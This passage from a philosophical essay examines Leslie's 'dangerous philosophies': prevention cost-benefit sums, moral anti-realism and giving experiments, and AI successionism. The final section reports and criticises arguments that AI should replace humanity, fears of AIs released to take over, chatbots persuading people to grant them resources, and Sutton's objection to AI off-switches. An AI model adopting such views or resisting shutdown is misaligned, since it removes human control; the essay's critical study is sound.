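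They assume that the programme would lower the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With 5 billion deaths in a world of fewer than 9 billion people, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then apply the highest official discount rate, 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade:

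$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion.

By their estimate, about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Counting only those years leaves a benefit of $517 billion, which is still more than the programme costs.

These sums are correct, but one comparison is slightly off. The average American's estimated risk of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about 1 per cent, is said to be about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. With 41,000 road deaths a year among 330 million people, the road risk over ten years is about 0.12 per cent, so the ratio is about eight.

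The estimates of risk are much less certain than the arithmetic. Shulman and Thornley mainly use Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. Cutting the risk per decade by 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of it, which is a modest aim. For living Americans, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by a little under 0.08 points. But if Ord's figures are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove more than two-fifths of the whole risk to be worth the money, which would be hard to achieve through laboratories and treaties.

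The other assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a larger cut in risk, of 0.5 percentage points, is more likely. With that cut, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. They also count only American lives, though a person-affecting view gives no reason to exclude everyone else.

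The pandemic measures on the list can be justified without Ord's figures. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so reducing the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the measures would cost, which is about $30 billion a year, but the calculation leaves out the benefit of preventing anything worse than COVID-19.

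A government that cared only about the living and acted consistently would thus spend far more on prevention than the United States does. Narveson's doctrine gives governments good reason to spend more, so it cannot explain why they spend so little. A more likely explanation is that politicians get little credit for preventing disasters, and that each country hopes others will pay.

The doctrine may still affect how people feel about extinction. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord recalls that when he was younger he "sometimes took comfort in the idea" that humanity's destruction might not be bad at all, because merely possible people cannot suffer from never existing. He later decided that protecting humanity's future might be our most important duty. His recollection shows that the doctrine can make extinction less troubling to someone, but it is not evidence that any programme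 has lost funding as a result.

Some measures, such as the refuges that Shulman and Thornley mention for helping civilisation recover, would do very little for people now alive. A negative utilitarian might also decline to fund them. A government that regarded the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss might go much further. It might build self-sustaining colonies cut off from the rest of the world, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would never accept such policies. They want governments to spend on refuges only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the long-term future, and they encourage people who share that concern to persuade others. Citizens who believed that possible people do not matter would presumably be willing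 to pay less.

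## Relativism and the denial of moral truth

Narveson thought that preferring a universe with more happy people was a matter of taste. Some philosophers hold a similar view of all moral judgements, including the judgement that human extinction would be terrible. Their theories do not favour extinction, and most of these philosophers would presumably dread it as much as anyone. Leslie nonetheless listed the theories among the dangers to survival because he thought they implied that nothing is really worth struggling for.

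### Three positions on moral truth

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Relativists, non-cognitivists and error theorists are anti-realists because they deny this, but they disagree about what people are doing when they make moral judgements.

For a moral relativist, "human extinction would be terrible" is true by the standards of nearly every existing society and false by those of a sect that wants humanity to end. A relativist can call extinction terrible even though an empty Earth would have no societies and therefore no standards. She is applying her present standards to an imagined future, much as a historian can call a vanished empire cruel by modern standards.

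Non-cognitivists think moral sentences express attitudes or prescriptions and do not state facts. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer defended a version called emotivism in 1936. In his view, calling a theft wrong adds no information to the statement that someone stole. It only shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. By the same reasoning, "Human extinction would be terrible" expresses the speaker's horror at extinction but does not state a fact.

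The American philosopher Charles Stevenson added that people use moral words to influence one another, so the sentence means roughly "I dread extinction; do so as well." This helped him explain how people can agree on all the facts and still disagree morally. For example, Narveson and J. J. C. Smart could agree about how many beings a universe contains and how happy those beings are, and each could still try to change the other's attitude to that universe.

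R. M. Hare compared moral judgements to commands. Under his theory, prescriptivism, a speaker must also be willing to apply the same command to every similar case, including those in which she would be the person affected. Someone who calls extinction terrible is therefore telling people to prevent it. This is a difficulty for the theory if the cause is a nearby exploding star, which nobody could stop. Hare could answer that the judgement tells people what to choose if they ever have the choice. Emotivists don't have this difficulty, because people can be horrified by things they cannot change.

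Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral judgements are trying to state objective facts, but they think there are no such facts. The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie defended this view in 1977. His theory implies that "human extinction would be terrible" is false, just as "witches cause disease" is false. "Human extinction would be a blessing" is false for the same reason, if the speaker means that it would be objectively good, so the theory undermines the pessimist's moral case for extinction as much as anyone's moral case against it.

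### Leslie's objection and his own theory of value

Leslie argues that if any of these theories is true, nothing is really worth struggling for, and that people who come to believe nothing is worth the struggle may not struggle to survive. The spread of such theories would therefore make extinction more likely, mainly through neglect, since survival may require sacrifices and unpopular decisions.

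Leslie had long seen these theories as opposed to his own. *Value and existence* (1979), his book on why there is a world at all, has chapters called "Ethical Requiredness" and "Hostile Ethical Theories". He explained his theory to the philosopher Kirk Lougheed in *An interview with John Leslie* (2025). He said that a thing has intrinsic value if its existing all by itself would be better than there being nothing. He calls such a thing ethically required, which doesn't mean that anyone has a duty to produce it. For example, a dinosaur's pleasure in basking in the sun was worth having, although nobody was obliged to bring it about.

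Leslie's boldest claim is that an ethical requirement can itself create what it requires, so the world exists because it is good that it should. He found little sympathy for this idea as an Oxford student around 1960. Prescriptivism was "rampant", and if calling the world good meant commanding people to create or preserve it, only a buffoon would call it good.

Derek Parfit took the theory seriously but argued in the London Review of Books (1998) that the world's apparently pointless evils are a reason to reject it. Leslie answers that one ethical requirement can overrule another. For example, the need for humans to make free decisions may result in war. By his own account, then, the goodness of human life would not stop people from destroying themselves.

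The first step of the charge against relativism depends on objective value, though not on this theory of creation. Something can be worth struggling for in the sense that it is objectively good, or that it matters to the people struggling. Relativists and other anti-realists deny only that anything is worth a struggle in the first sense. Leslie needs to show that the second sense is not enough, and his opponents see no reason to accept that.

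Mackie's main objection to objective value was that it would be mysterious. No instrument could detect it, yet it would somehow be attached to things that science can describe. Leslie replies that if enjoying a piece by Mozart on Monday is good in itself, then enjoying the same piece in the same way on Friday must be good too. Goodness cannot differ between identical cases, so if it exists at all, it belongs necessarily to whatever has it, and Leslie sees nothing mysterious in that.

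This shows what objective value would be like, but not that it exists. Hare explained the same consistency without objective value, by requiring people to prescribe the same thing in similar cases. Leslie concedes that intrinsic value might be "as fictitious as dragons", and that he is less certain it is real than that two and two make four.

The second step of Leslie's argument is the psychological claim that believing in objective value makes people try harder to survive. This could be true even if objective value does not exist. If it is true, an error theorist who wanted humanity to survive might hesitate to publish. But if people try just as hard without the belief, Leslie could be wrong that denying objective value is dangerous, even if he is right that such value exists.

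### Caring about survival without objective value

Most people want themselves and their children to live, and would still want this if a philosopher persuaded them that it was only an attitude. A father pulls his child out of a river without first considering whether the child's survival is objectively good. Leslie told Lougheed that his own ethical beliefs "result mainly from social pressures". He has made those pressures his own because he thinks most of what people ask of him really is required. A relativist grows up under the same pressures and can make them her own for other reasons, such as affection for the people around her.

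Some well-known non-cognitivists cared more about future generations than Narveson did. J. J. C. Smart, a non-cognitivist, preferred the universe with twice as many happy beings and offered this preference as an attitude he hoped others would share. Hare argued that people who are glad to have been born should be willing to prescribe that others be born in similar circumstances, which gives merely possible people a weight that Narveson denied them. Two examples cannot show how most anti-realists behave, but they show that someone can hold the theories Leslie feared and still strongly favour more happy lives.

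Non-cognitivists can also readily explain why moral judgements affect conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), such judgements typically motivate people at least to some degree. If emotivism or prescriptivism is true, this is because judging extinction terrible already involves being against it. Realists have to explain how recognising a fact moves anyone to act. Some think moral beliefs can do this alone, and others think a person must also want to do what is right. The non-cognitivist explanation does not fully answer Leslie, who could accept that people who call extinction terrible are motivated to prevent it, and still fear that fewer of them will call it terrible once they learn that the words state no fact.

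In *Ethics*, the British philosopher Simon Blackburn says that people are bothered by the worry that ethical claims are "a kind of sham", a fear he has tried to remove. He is an expressivist, a modern successor to the emotivists, and he argues that expressivists can say nearly everything that realists say. On his view, adding that it is *true* that extinction would be terrible only repeats that it would be terrible. Saying that it would be terrible even if nobody minded expresses horror, now, at a future in which people have stopped minding. An expressivist can therefore say that Horstmann was simply wrong if he meant his praise of nuclear annihilation, and need not add that Horstmann was right by his own standards.

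Leslie objects to the same feature of prescriptivism. If "you ought to feed the starving girl" means "feed her", then saying it is a fact that one ought to accept this prescription just means "accept it". Blackburn would agree that talk of facts adds little here, but he denies that people lose anything they need, because someone who already thinks the girl must eat doesn't need a further fact before acting.

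A more technical objection, due to the British philosopher Peter Geach, concerns arguments such as this one:

1. If human extinction would be terrible, governments should pay to prevent it.
2. Human extinction would be terrible.
3. So governments should pay to prevent it.

The conclusion follows. But a person can accept the first line without feeling any horror at extinction, so "would be terrible" cannot express horror there. If it does express horror in the second line, its meaning has changed and the conclusion no longer follows. Blackburn once suggested that the first line expresses disapproval of combining horror at extinction with opposition to the payments. Someone who accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion would then disapprove of her own attitudes. Critics answer that this would be a moral fault, whereas accepting the premises of a valid argument and rejecting its conclusion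 is a contradiction. The objection is serious for expressivism as a theory of language, but it is no reason to think that expressivists care less about survival.

Relativists find it harder to say that someone who welcomes extinction is mistaken, because that view may be true by the person's own standards. Relativists can still condemn and resist that person by their own standards. Relativism does not require them to be tolerant, since a duty of tolerance would also hold only relative to some standards. Yet people often infer from relativism that no group may judge another, and this mistake could be dangerous if a group were trying to obtain a weapon that could kill everyone.

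### Realists who doubt that survival is good

Someone can believe in objective value without believing that humanity's survival has it. Parfit defended objective moral truth at great length, but Mogensen describes his discussion of whether the future will be worth its suffering as brief and inconclusive. Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp considers the value of the planet's continued existence an open question because there is so much suffering on it. A moral realist could also agree with Benatar that it would be better if there were no more people, or believe that replacing humans with machines would be objectively better.

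Leslie's own metaphysics could make extinction seem less important. He believes that reality consists of infinitely many minds, each infinite in value because it eternally contemplates everything worth contemplating. If humanity died out, infinite value would remain. Leslie evidently still thinks human lives are worth preserving, but anyone who accepted his view would have a reason to be calm about extinction that no relativist has.

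Realism may also encourage deliberate destruction. A person who believes it is objectively true that humanity should end, and who has no objection to killing, may be less willing to compromise than someone who regards the same aim as a personal preference. So even if realism makes people less likely to neglect human survival, it might make the few who oppose survival more dangerous.

### Experiments on giving and cheating

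In *Moral realism as moral motivation* (2012), Liane Young and A. J. Durwin, psychologists at Boston College, tested whether thinking about objective morality changes what people do. In the first experiment, Durwin spoke to 138 passers-by near subway stations in Boston while collecting money for a charity that helps poor children around the world. Before presenting the charity, Durwin asked one group whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong", wherever a person comes from. Durwin asked a second group a question suggesting that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. The control group heard neither question.

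In the second experiment, Young and Durwin paid 200 people 11 cents each to answer questions online, including how much of a hypothetical $20 they would give to a charity of their choice. The anti-realist question now suggested that people must each discover their own moral truths, and the control group answered a question about the benefits of online studies. Young and Durwin excluded nine people who disagreed with the question or did not finish the study.

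Passers-by who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as the others. The exact donor numbers in the table follow from the test statistics in the article.

| Question | Passers-by who donated | Average sum offered online | Offered anything online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 23 of 46 (50%) | $9.86 | 59 of 74 (80%) |
| Anti-realist | 11 of 45 (24%) | $7.32 | 52 of 58 (90%) |
| Control | 11 of 47 (23%) | $6.17 | 53 of 59 (90%) |

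Leslie feared that denying objective value makes people do less. If he was right, people who heard the anti-realist question should have given less than the control group, but in both experiments they gave about the same or slightly more. The groups were so small that the experiments could easily have missed a real drop of ten percentage points. In 2013, two other psychologists, Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak, published results more favourable to Leslie. They found that people who had read an argument for relativism were more likely to cheat when they stood to gain than people who had read an argument for absolute moral standards.

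The effect of the realist question is also uncertain. Durwin knew what the experiment was meant to show, though Young and Durwin say canvassers who did not know found the same basic pattern. The question mentioned people from anywhere in the world just before a request to help children around the world, so it may have worked by reminding passers-by of distant strangers. That explanation fits the online results less well, since people there chose their own charity. But online, the realist question raised the average offer only because more people offered the full $20. Slightly fewer people offered anything, though that difference could be due to chance.

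All but one of the passers-by who heard either question agreed with it, as did 195 of the 200 people online. The experiments therefore compared people who had different thoughts in mind for a few minutes, whereas Leslie was worried about lasting convictions. Young and Durwin acknowledge that they could not measure what anyone believed beforehand. They also mention other researchers who observed how ethicists with different views on moral truth behave and suggested that such views may make no difference to conduct.

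No direct replication of the charity experiments appears to have been published, and an attempt to repeat a related experiment failed. In 2008 three researchers reported that people who recalled the Ten Commandments cheated less on a set of puzzles than people who recalled books they had read at school. The Ten Commandments group claimed to have solved about one and a half fewer puzzles on average. Young and Durwin suggested that such moral reminders might work by making people think of morality as objective. But when 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants, they found no reduction in cheating, according to Medical Xpress' *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior, replication effort concludes* (2018). This is a good reason to doubt that one question put to a stranger can double donations, although it does not refute the charity study, which used a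 different prompt and measured something else.

Even if the effect is real, a donation is a poor guide to how people would respond to a threat to the species. Donors to charity give up money for strangers, whereas people who fund the prevention of a nuclear war or a pandemic also protect themselves. Young and Durwin deliberately chose a cause that almost everyone considers good, and thought controversial causes might give different results. In addition, a few officials make the most important decisions about survival, over years and under pressure from voters, allies and rivals.

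Leslie's worry is more plausible for measures that would benefit only people in the distant future, such as refuges that might allow civilisation to recover. People's affection for their children and grandchildren does not extend to those living ten thousand years from now. Concern for such distant people depends more on moral argument, and someone who came to think that moral arguments establish nothing might stop caring about them. But if the Boston results are a guide, people who no longer have objective morality in mind return to their usual level of generosity, and nearly one in four of those passers-by still gave money to a stranger in the street.

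## The view that AI should replace humanity

In his February 1996 article, Leslie reported that several AI researchers thought it might be a good thing if computers replaced all of humanity. Many in the field expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and these researchers thought computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived than humans. Leslie suspected that this view was bad philosophy, because such computers might never be conscious and so might never have lives worth living.

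People who think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity are now called successionists. Most are optimists. Unlike pessimists, who would prefer an empty world, they look forward to a full one and do not mind if it has no humans.

### From mind children to a worthy successor

The best-known depiction of the view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been usurped by its "own artificial progeny" (quoted in The New Atlantis, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*). This did not alarm him, because he regarded the machines as "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted in Jan Kulveit, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a 2024 article about AI and extinction, names Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research,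 as sources of the idea that replacement could be desirable.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written a book about "ems" (software copies of human brains), expressed a similar judgement when a blogger asked him to rate several futures from 0 to 10. In his answers, which Econlib (2016) published, he gave 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the age of ems, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans die out a year after that age begins. Hanson added that he claimed expertise on facts, not values. Ems would begin as copies of particular people, so he was not rating a world of wholly alien machines.

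Google co-founder Larry Page defended digital life in an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In 2022 the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and has, in his words, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

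The most eminent scientist to defend succession is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025. In the abstract of his UCLA lecture *The future of AI* (2026), Sutton wrote that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and that, if so, people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

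In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that we would want it to replace us. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether humanity was the best carrier. He suggested that if AI could spread consciousness much further and have experiences that humans cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI could remain a tool, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

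Over drinks, one guest, a biologist, said he hoped humans would merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Another, a researcher from a major AI company, thought it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI learns from human writing.

Nobody knows how many people agree with him. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks the number is small but that they hold very influential positions. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because they expect it to be fitter to survive. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a commentary that attacks successionism, treats the first group as utilitarians and the second as accelerationists, though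 someone can expect AI to be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

### Shiller's defence of replacement

The argument for replacement can be set out in four steps:

1. What makes a future good is the well-being in it, or other valuable traits such as wisdom and creativity, whatever species has them.
2. Machines could have well-being and these other traits.
3. They could have much more of them than humans could with the same land, energy and materials.
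4. So a future in which machines replaced humans would be better than one in which humans remained.

The fullest defence of this reasoning is *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017). The four steps lead only to the conclusion that one future is better than another, so Shiller needs a further principle about what to do. He argues that we should make a modest sacrifice when it would make the lives of later generations much better, even if it changes who those future beings are.

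Shiller supports this with a weaker principle that many people already accept, that we should not benefit ourselves at a far greater loss to future generations. This is why it seems wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, even though the people born afterwards would not otherwise have existed. The objection must be that their lives go less well than the lives of the people who would have existed instead. If we should avoid making future lives worse, Shiller sees no good reason not to try to make them better as well.

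One possible reason is that we owe our successors decent lives but not the best possible ones. If a decent life has a well-being of at least 5, and our choices could lead to future lives at 2, 6 or 60, then we must not choose 2 over 6 but may choose 6 over 60. Shiller could call this limit arbitrary, and its exact position probably is, but many ordinary duties have blurred limits. Parents, for example, must not neglect their children but need not give them the best childhood money can buy.

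Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures could live significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation having fewer children until the last humans grow old in the company of their artificial progeny. He would not stop anyone from having natural children. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but does not say it is a duty.

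At one point he allows that a token number of humans might live on in small communities, for the sake of diversity. A species with a few thousand healthy members is not extinct, so he has given up the most alarming part of his thesis, human extinction. His argument is then mainly about who should have most of the Earth's resources.

Tännsjö, who reviewed Leslie's book in 1997, later argued for replacement himself. In a Swedish passage that Knutsson translates, he says it is good for old people to make way for the young, who see the world with fresh eyes. He then asks why "we" would not also step down for beings who were wiser, more peaceful and better at surviving threats to their existence, if we could create them. He expects genetically improved beings to come first and artificial intelligences later, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that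 Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual replacement in mind. But the comparison with generations omits that old people usually want their children and grandchildren to outlive them, which helps them accept their own deaths.

### Speciesism and attachment to one's own kind

During their argument, Page accused Musk of speciesism, a term modeled on "racism" that means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. If a machine could suffer as much as a dog, ignoring its pain just because it runs on silicon would be hard to defend.

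The principle of giving equal weight to equal interests applies to machines that exist, and nobody mistreats a machine by never building it. Nor does the principle entitle one being to displace another who would get less out of life. A cheerful woman has no claim to her gloomy neighbour's house just because she would enjoy it more. To conclude that machines should replace us, one must also believe that individuals matter only for what they add to total wellbeing. Traditional utilitarians accept this, but a person can reject speciesism without accepting it.

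Accelerationists want to increase intelligence, complexity and energy use rather than well-being. These are strange things to value for their own sake. Random noise is maximally complex on one common mathematical definition, and a burning forest uses a lot of energy. Verdon says that we should follow the "will of the universe", and accelerationists argue that evolution moves towards higher intelligence. Evolution has no such general direction, since bacteria still vastly outnumber intelligent organisms. Even if evolution did have this direction, that would not make the result good.

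Vox replies to successionists that value is always value *to someone*, and that "we're valuable to us". If this means only that every good experience belongs to somebody, a successionist can agree, because conscious machines would be somebody. The reply is stronger if it means that nothing is valuable unless some being cares about it. Then there is no cosmic standard by which machines could be better than humans, and people who care about humanity do not have to prove that it deserves to continue.

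The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in "The Human Prejudice". He imagined well-meaning aliens who concluded, on good impartial grounds, that they should get rid of us, and thought the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?" AI Frontiers recommends a theory it calls Eigenism, under which people should care more about those more closely connected to them. A mother would then put her own child before a stranger, and humans could treat machines kindly without letting them replace humanity.

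This is a good defence for people who already feel attached to humanity, but it doesn't establish whom they should feel attached to. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day may be more closely connected with it than with most living people, and on Eigenist principles she might have reason to favour it over them. Defenders of attachment also have to explain why preferring one's own species is acceptable when preferring one's own race is not. The best answer is probably that humans who want children and grandchildren are not taking anything from existing beings, whereas racists do wrong to existing people. That answer would be weaker once conscious machines existed and needed some of the same land and electricity.

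### Whether the machines would be conscious

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He argues briefly that artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do, and that if neurons control everything we do, a machine built on the same plan should behave as we do. He admits it is open to debate whether the machine would also have experiences. Today's AI models do not copy the brain neuron by neuron, so his argument does not show that they are conscious. Because they learn from human writing, they would probably describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any.

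Mogensen told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that very sophisticated agents might have no conscious experience at all, and that the stakes are high because software is easy to copy. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, were clearly distinct individuals, and had art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Almost any AI would develop some of these, such as science, because physics is useful whatever the AI's goals, but it might not develop music.

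If the machines were not conscious, replacing humanity with them would leave nobody for whom things could go well. The researcher in New York who expected the human spirit to live on in AI did not need to assume that AI would be conscious, but what he described sounds less like a successor than a library, which preserves what people wrote without enjoying any of it.

Even so, doubt would not stop everyone. Suppose machines have a one in ten chance of being conscious and, if they are, would produce 100 times as much well-being as humans. Replacing humanity now would then have an expected value of

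0.1 × 100 = 10

times that of keeping humans. Someone who cared only about the expected total would take the gamble, despite a nine in ten chance of losing everything. But she would do better to wait. If people first found out whether machines were conscious, and replaced humanity only if they were, the expected value would be

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

A thousand years of research would take up only a millionth of a future that might last a billion years. On these figures, hurrying would make sense only if humanity had more than about an 8 per cent chance of dying out before it found the answer.

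Leslie's doubt about machine consciousness is therefore a strong reason to delay replacing humanity, but a weak defence of humanity in the long run. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance", especially when it is the claim that we can never know whether we have created conscious machines. He adds that it does not address the moral question. A critic who relies on it alone would have to give up her objection if scientists came to understand consciousness and found it in machines.

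### Whether machines would do better with the same resources

According to Shiller, evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not well-being. We age, fall ill, want things we cannot have, and treat each other cruelly. We have also turned a large share of the Earth's surface into farmland to feed ourselves. Artificial creatures could be healthy, wise and even-tempered, and would not need farms.

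Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life better, because difficult achievements are worth more than easy ones. He replies that designers could build the right amount of difficulty into artificial lives too, and that human lives are very unlikely to have the right amount already. We don't teach children to be bad with money so that becoming solvent later will be a greater achievement. The second objection is that medicine and genetic engineering might perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks starting afresh will be easier, because the human body wasn't designed for easy repair. The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that designers could create beings far more varied than humans, who all share much the same psychology.

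These are good answers about the best machines anyone could build, but they do not show that people will build them. Sutton's reasons for expecting succession also conflict with Shiller's reasons for welcoming it. Sutton expects the most intelligent things to gain resources and power over time. If machines come to dominate this way, competition will have selected them for gaining power, just as evolution selected our ancestors for survival. Shiller blames our evolutionary history for many of our vices. Kulveit similarly complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable, then treat it as support for whichever form is likely to happen if nobody intervenes.

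The third premise also assumes that humans and machines must compete for the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss machines that could turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans. They consider a compromise in which such machines receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. AI Frontiers complains that humans would "get to live in a terrarium", but our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so 0.01 per cent of them would be at least ten million.

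Someone who wants the largest possible total loses at most one ten-thousandth of it by compromising. She should prefer to share if a violent takeover is even that much less likely to succeed than a peaceful division. The argument for replacement thus gives little reason to get rid of the last humans, and even a slight doubt about whether machines are conscious is a much stronger reason to keep them.

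AI Frontiers replies that utilitarians may be unable to arrange such a compromise. If voters decided to keep humans in control of AI, some utilitarians might release AIs able to take over, accepting a risk of human extinction for the sake of a better future. This is a reasonable fear about anyone who trusts utilitarian calculations more than a democratic decision, but AI Frontiers has little evidence that anyone is planning such a release. Its evidence is largely the friendships, marriages and careers that link AI companies to the effective altruism movement, and it grants that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

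### Consent and inevitability

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that succession is inevitable. He claimed that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

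The first step is weaker than it looks, because countries with no common government have sometimes managed to restrain a technology. Nearly all of them agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, one of the dangers that worried Leslie most. The last step roughly holds between humans and other animals but not among humans, since the cleverest people seldom rule. Even if all four steps are correct, they show that machines or augmented humans will hold most of the power, and Sutton counts both as succession. They do not show that ordinary humans will die out. Nor does it follow that we should welcome succession, since we try to postpone death even though it is inevitable.

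Sutton told Patel that he wants any change to be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and that he is open to change because he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". Elsewhere he has been more relaxed about what happens to humans. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quoting The Wall Street Journal, says that when a reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". AI Frontiers quotes him as saying it would be "OK" for humans to go extinct if they were really holding the universe back. Perhaps he means that human extinction might be acceptable, but not if it happened violently. But a reader who saw only the last two remarks could easily conclude that consent hardly matters.

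Sutton also compares AIs to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want such a button, but they would want somebody to stop a grown son who was about to kill them. The comparison also assumes that AIs already matter as children do. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If such systems turn out to be conscious and to want freedom, he will have a point. But that would be a reason not to create them until we know how to live with them, and he does not seem to draw that conclusion.

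Patel also argued that we would not happily hand power to future humans, even though they would be our kin, if we expected them to be Nazis. He suggested that people try to give AIs good values, much as parents do for their children, without planning everything the AIs will do. Sutton wondered whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel did not think so, but thought that honesty and a refusal to cause harm would be reasonable aims.

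A peaceful replacement, like voluntary extinction, would need nearly everyone's agreement, because any group that kept having children would remain. Kulveit doubts this is possible. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. He also notes that chatbots have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If a population agreed to die out after talking to much more persuasive machines, it would be unclear whether it had consented.

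Shiller would accept humanity's refusal to be replaced, but the four-step argument on its own does not require this, because it ranks futures without considering how they are reached. For the same reason, Knutsson could object that traditional utilitarianism could justify killing and replacing everyone. A successionist who rejects violence must either add a principle against killing or predict that violence would have bad results.

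### How the argument compares with Leslie's list

Leslie treated the view that AI should replace humanity and the denial that extinction would be a tragedy as two examples of bad philosophy. The two have less in common than this grouping suggests, and several beliefs on his list are reasons against replacement.

| Belief | What it implies about replacing humans with happy machines |
|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism (strong form) | The machines' happiness counts for nothing, and any additional suffering makes replacement worse |
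| Antinatalism | It would be good if people stopped having children, but wrong to create new minds that can suffer |
| Denial that merely possible people matter | Nobody has a reason to create the machines for their own sake, but people may freely choose to die out |
| Relativism and other denials of moral truth | The machines' future is not objectively better, and neither is ours |
| Traditional utilitarianism (not on Leslie's list) | Replacement is right if it produces the greatest total |

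The most direct way to block the argument is to deny that merely possible people matter. The blissful robots Tännsjö imagines in the sky are merely possible, so Narveson would say we have no duty to create them. In *Who Cares?*, Tännsjö (2021) rejects that position, which he calls actualism, along with pessimism. He thinks it is of the utmost importance that happy sentient life continue indefinitely, and he would endure even a global despotism if that were the only way to save civilisation from global heating. He bases this on the total view, which he accepts along with its repugnant conclusion. He argues strongly against indifference to extinction, but the same concern for happy life leads him to welcome our replacement.

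Shiller's version is harder to reject because it compares better and worse lives for whoever comes next, and some philosophers who see no reason to create more happy people still accept such comparisons. Frick, for example, thinks that if somebody is going to exist anyway, it is better for a happier person to exist than a less happy one. If the happier person can be a machine, this view favours creating the machine over a human child. Frick could still object that humanity is valuable for its own sake, but he would then have to weigh that value against the machines' better lives.

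Leslie's own philosophy also leaves him open to the argument for replacing humanity. Shiller cites Leslie's 1989 article "The Need to Generate Happy People" for the idea that we should create as many well-off people as possible. Leslie also believed in objective value, so he could not simply reply that humans are valuable to humans. In the 1996 article, his only answer to the computer experts is his doubt about machine consciousness. Someone who shares his other views but comes to believe that machines are conscious would have a strong reason to want very many of them. In this case, relativism could make people more willing to struggle for survival, rather than less willing as Leslie thought, because they would no longer feel obliged to justify their survival by an objective standard.

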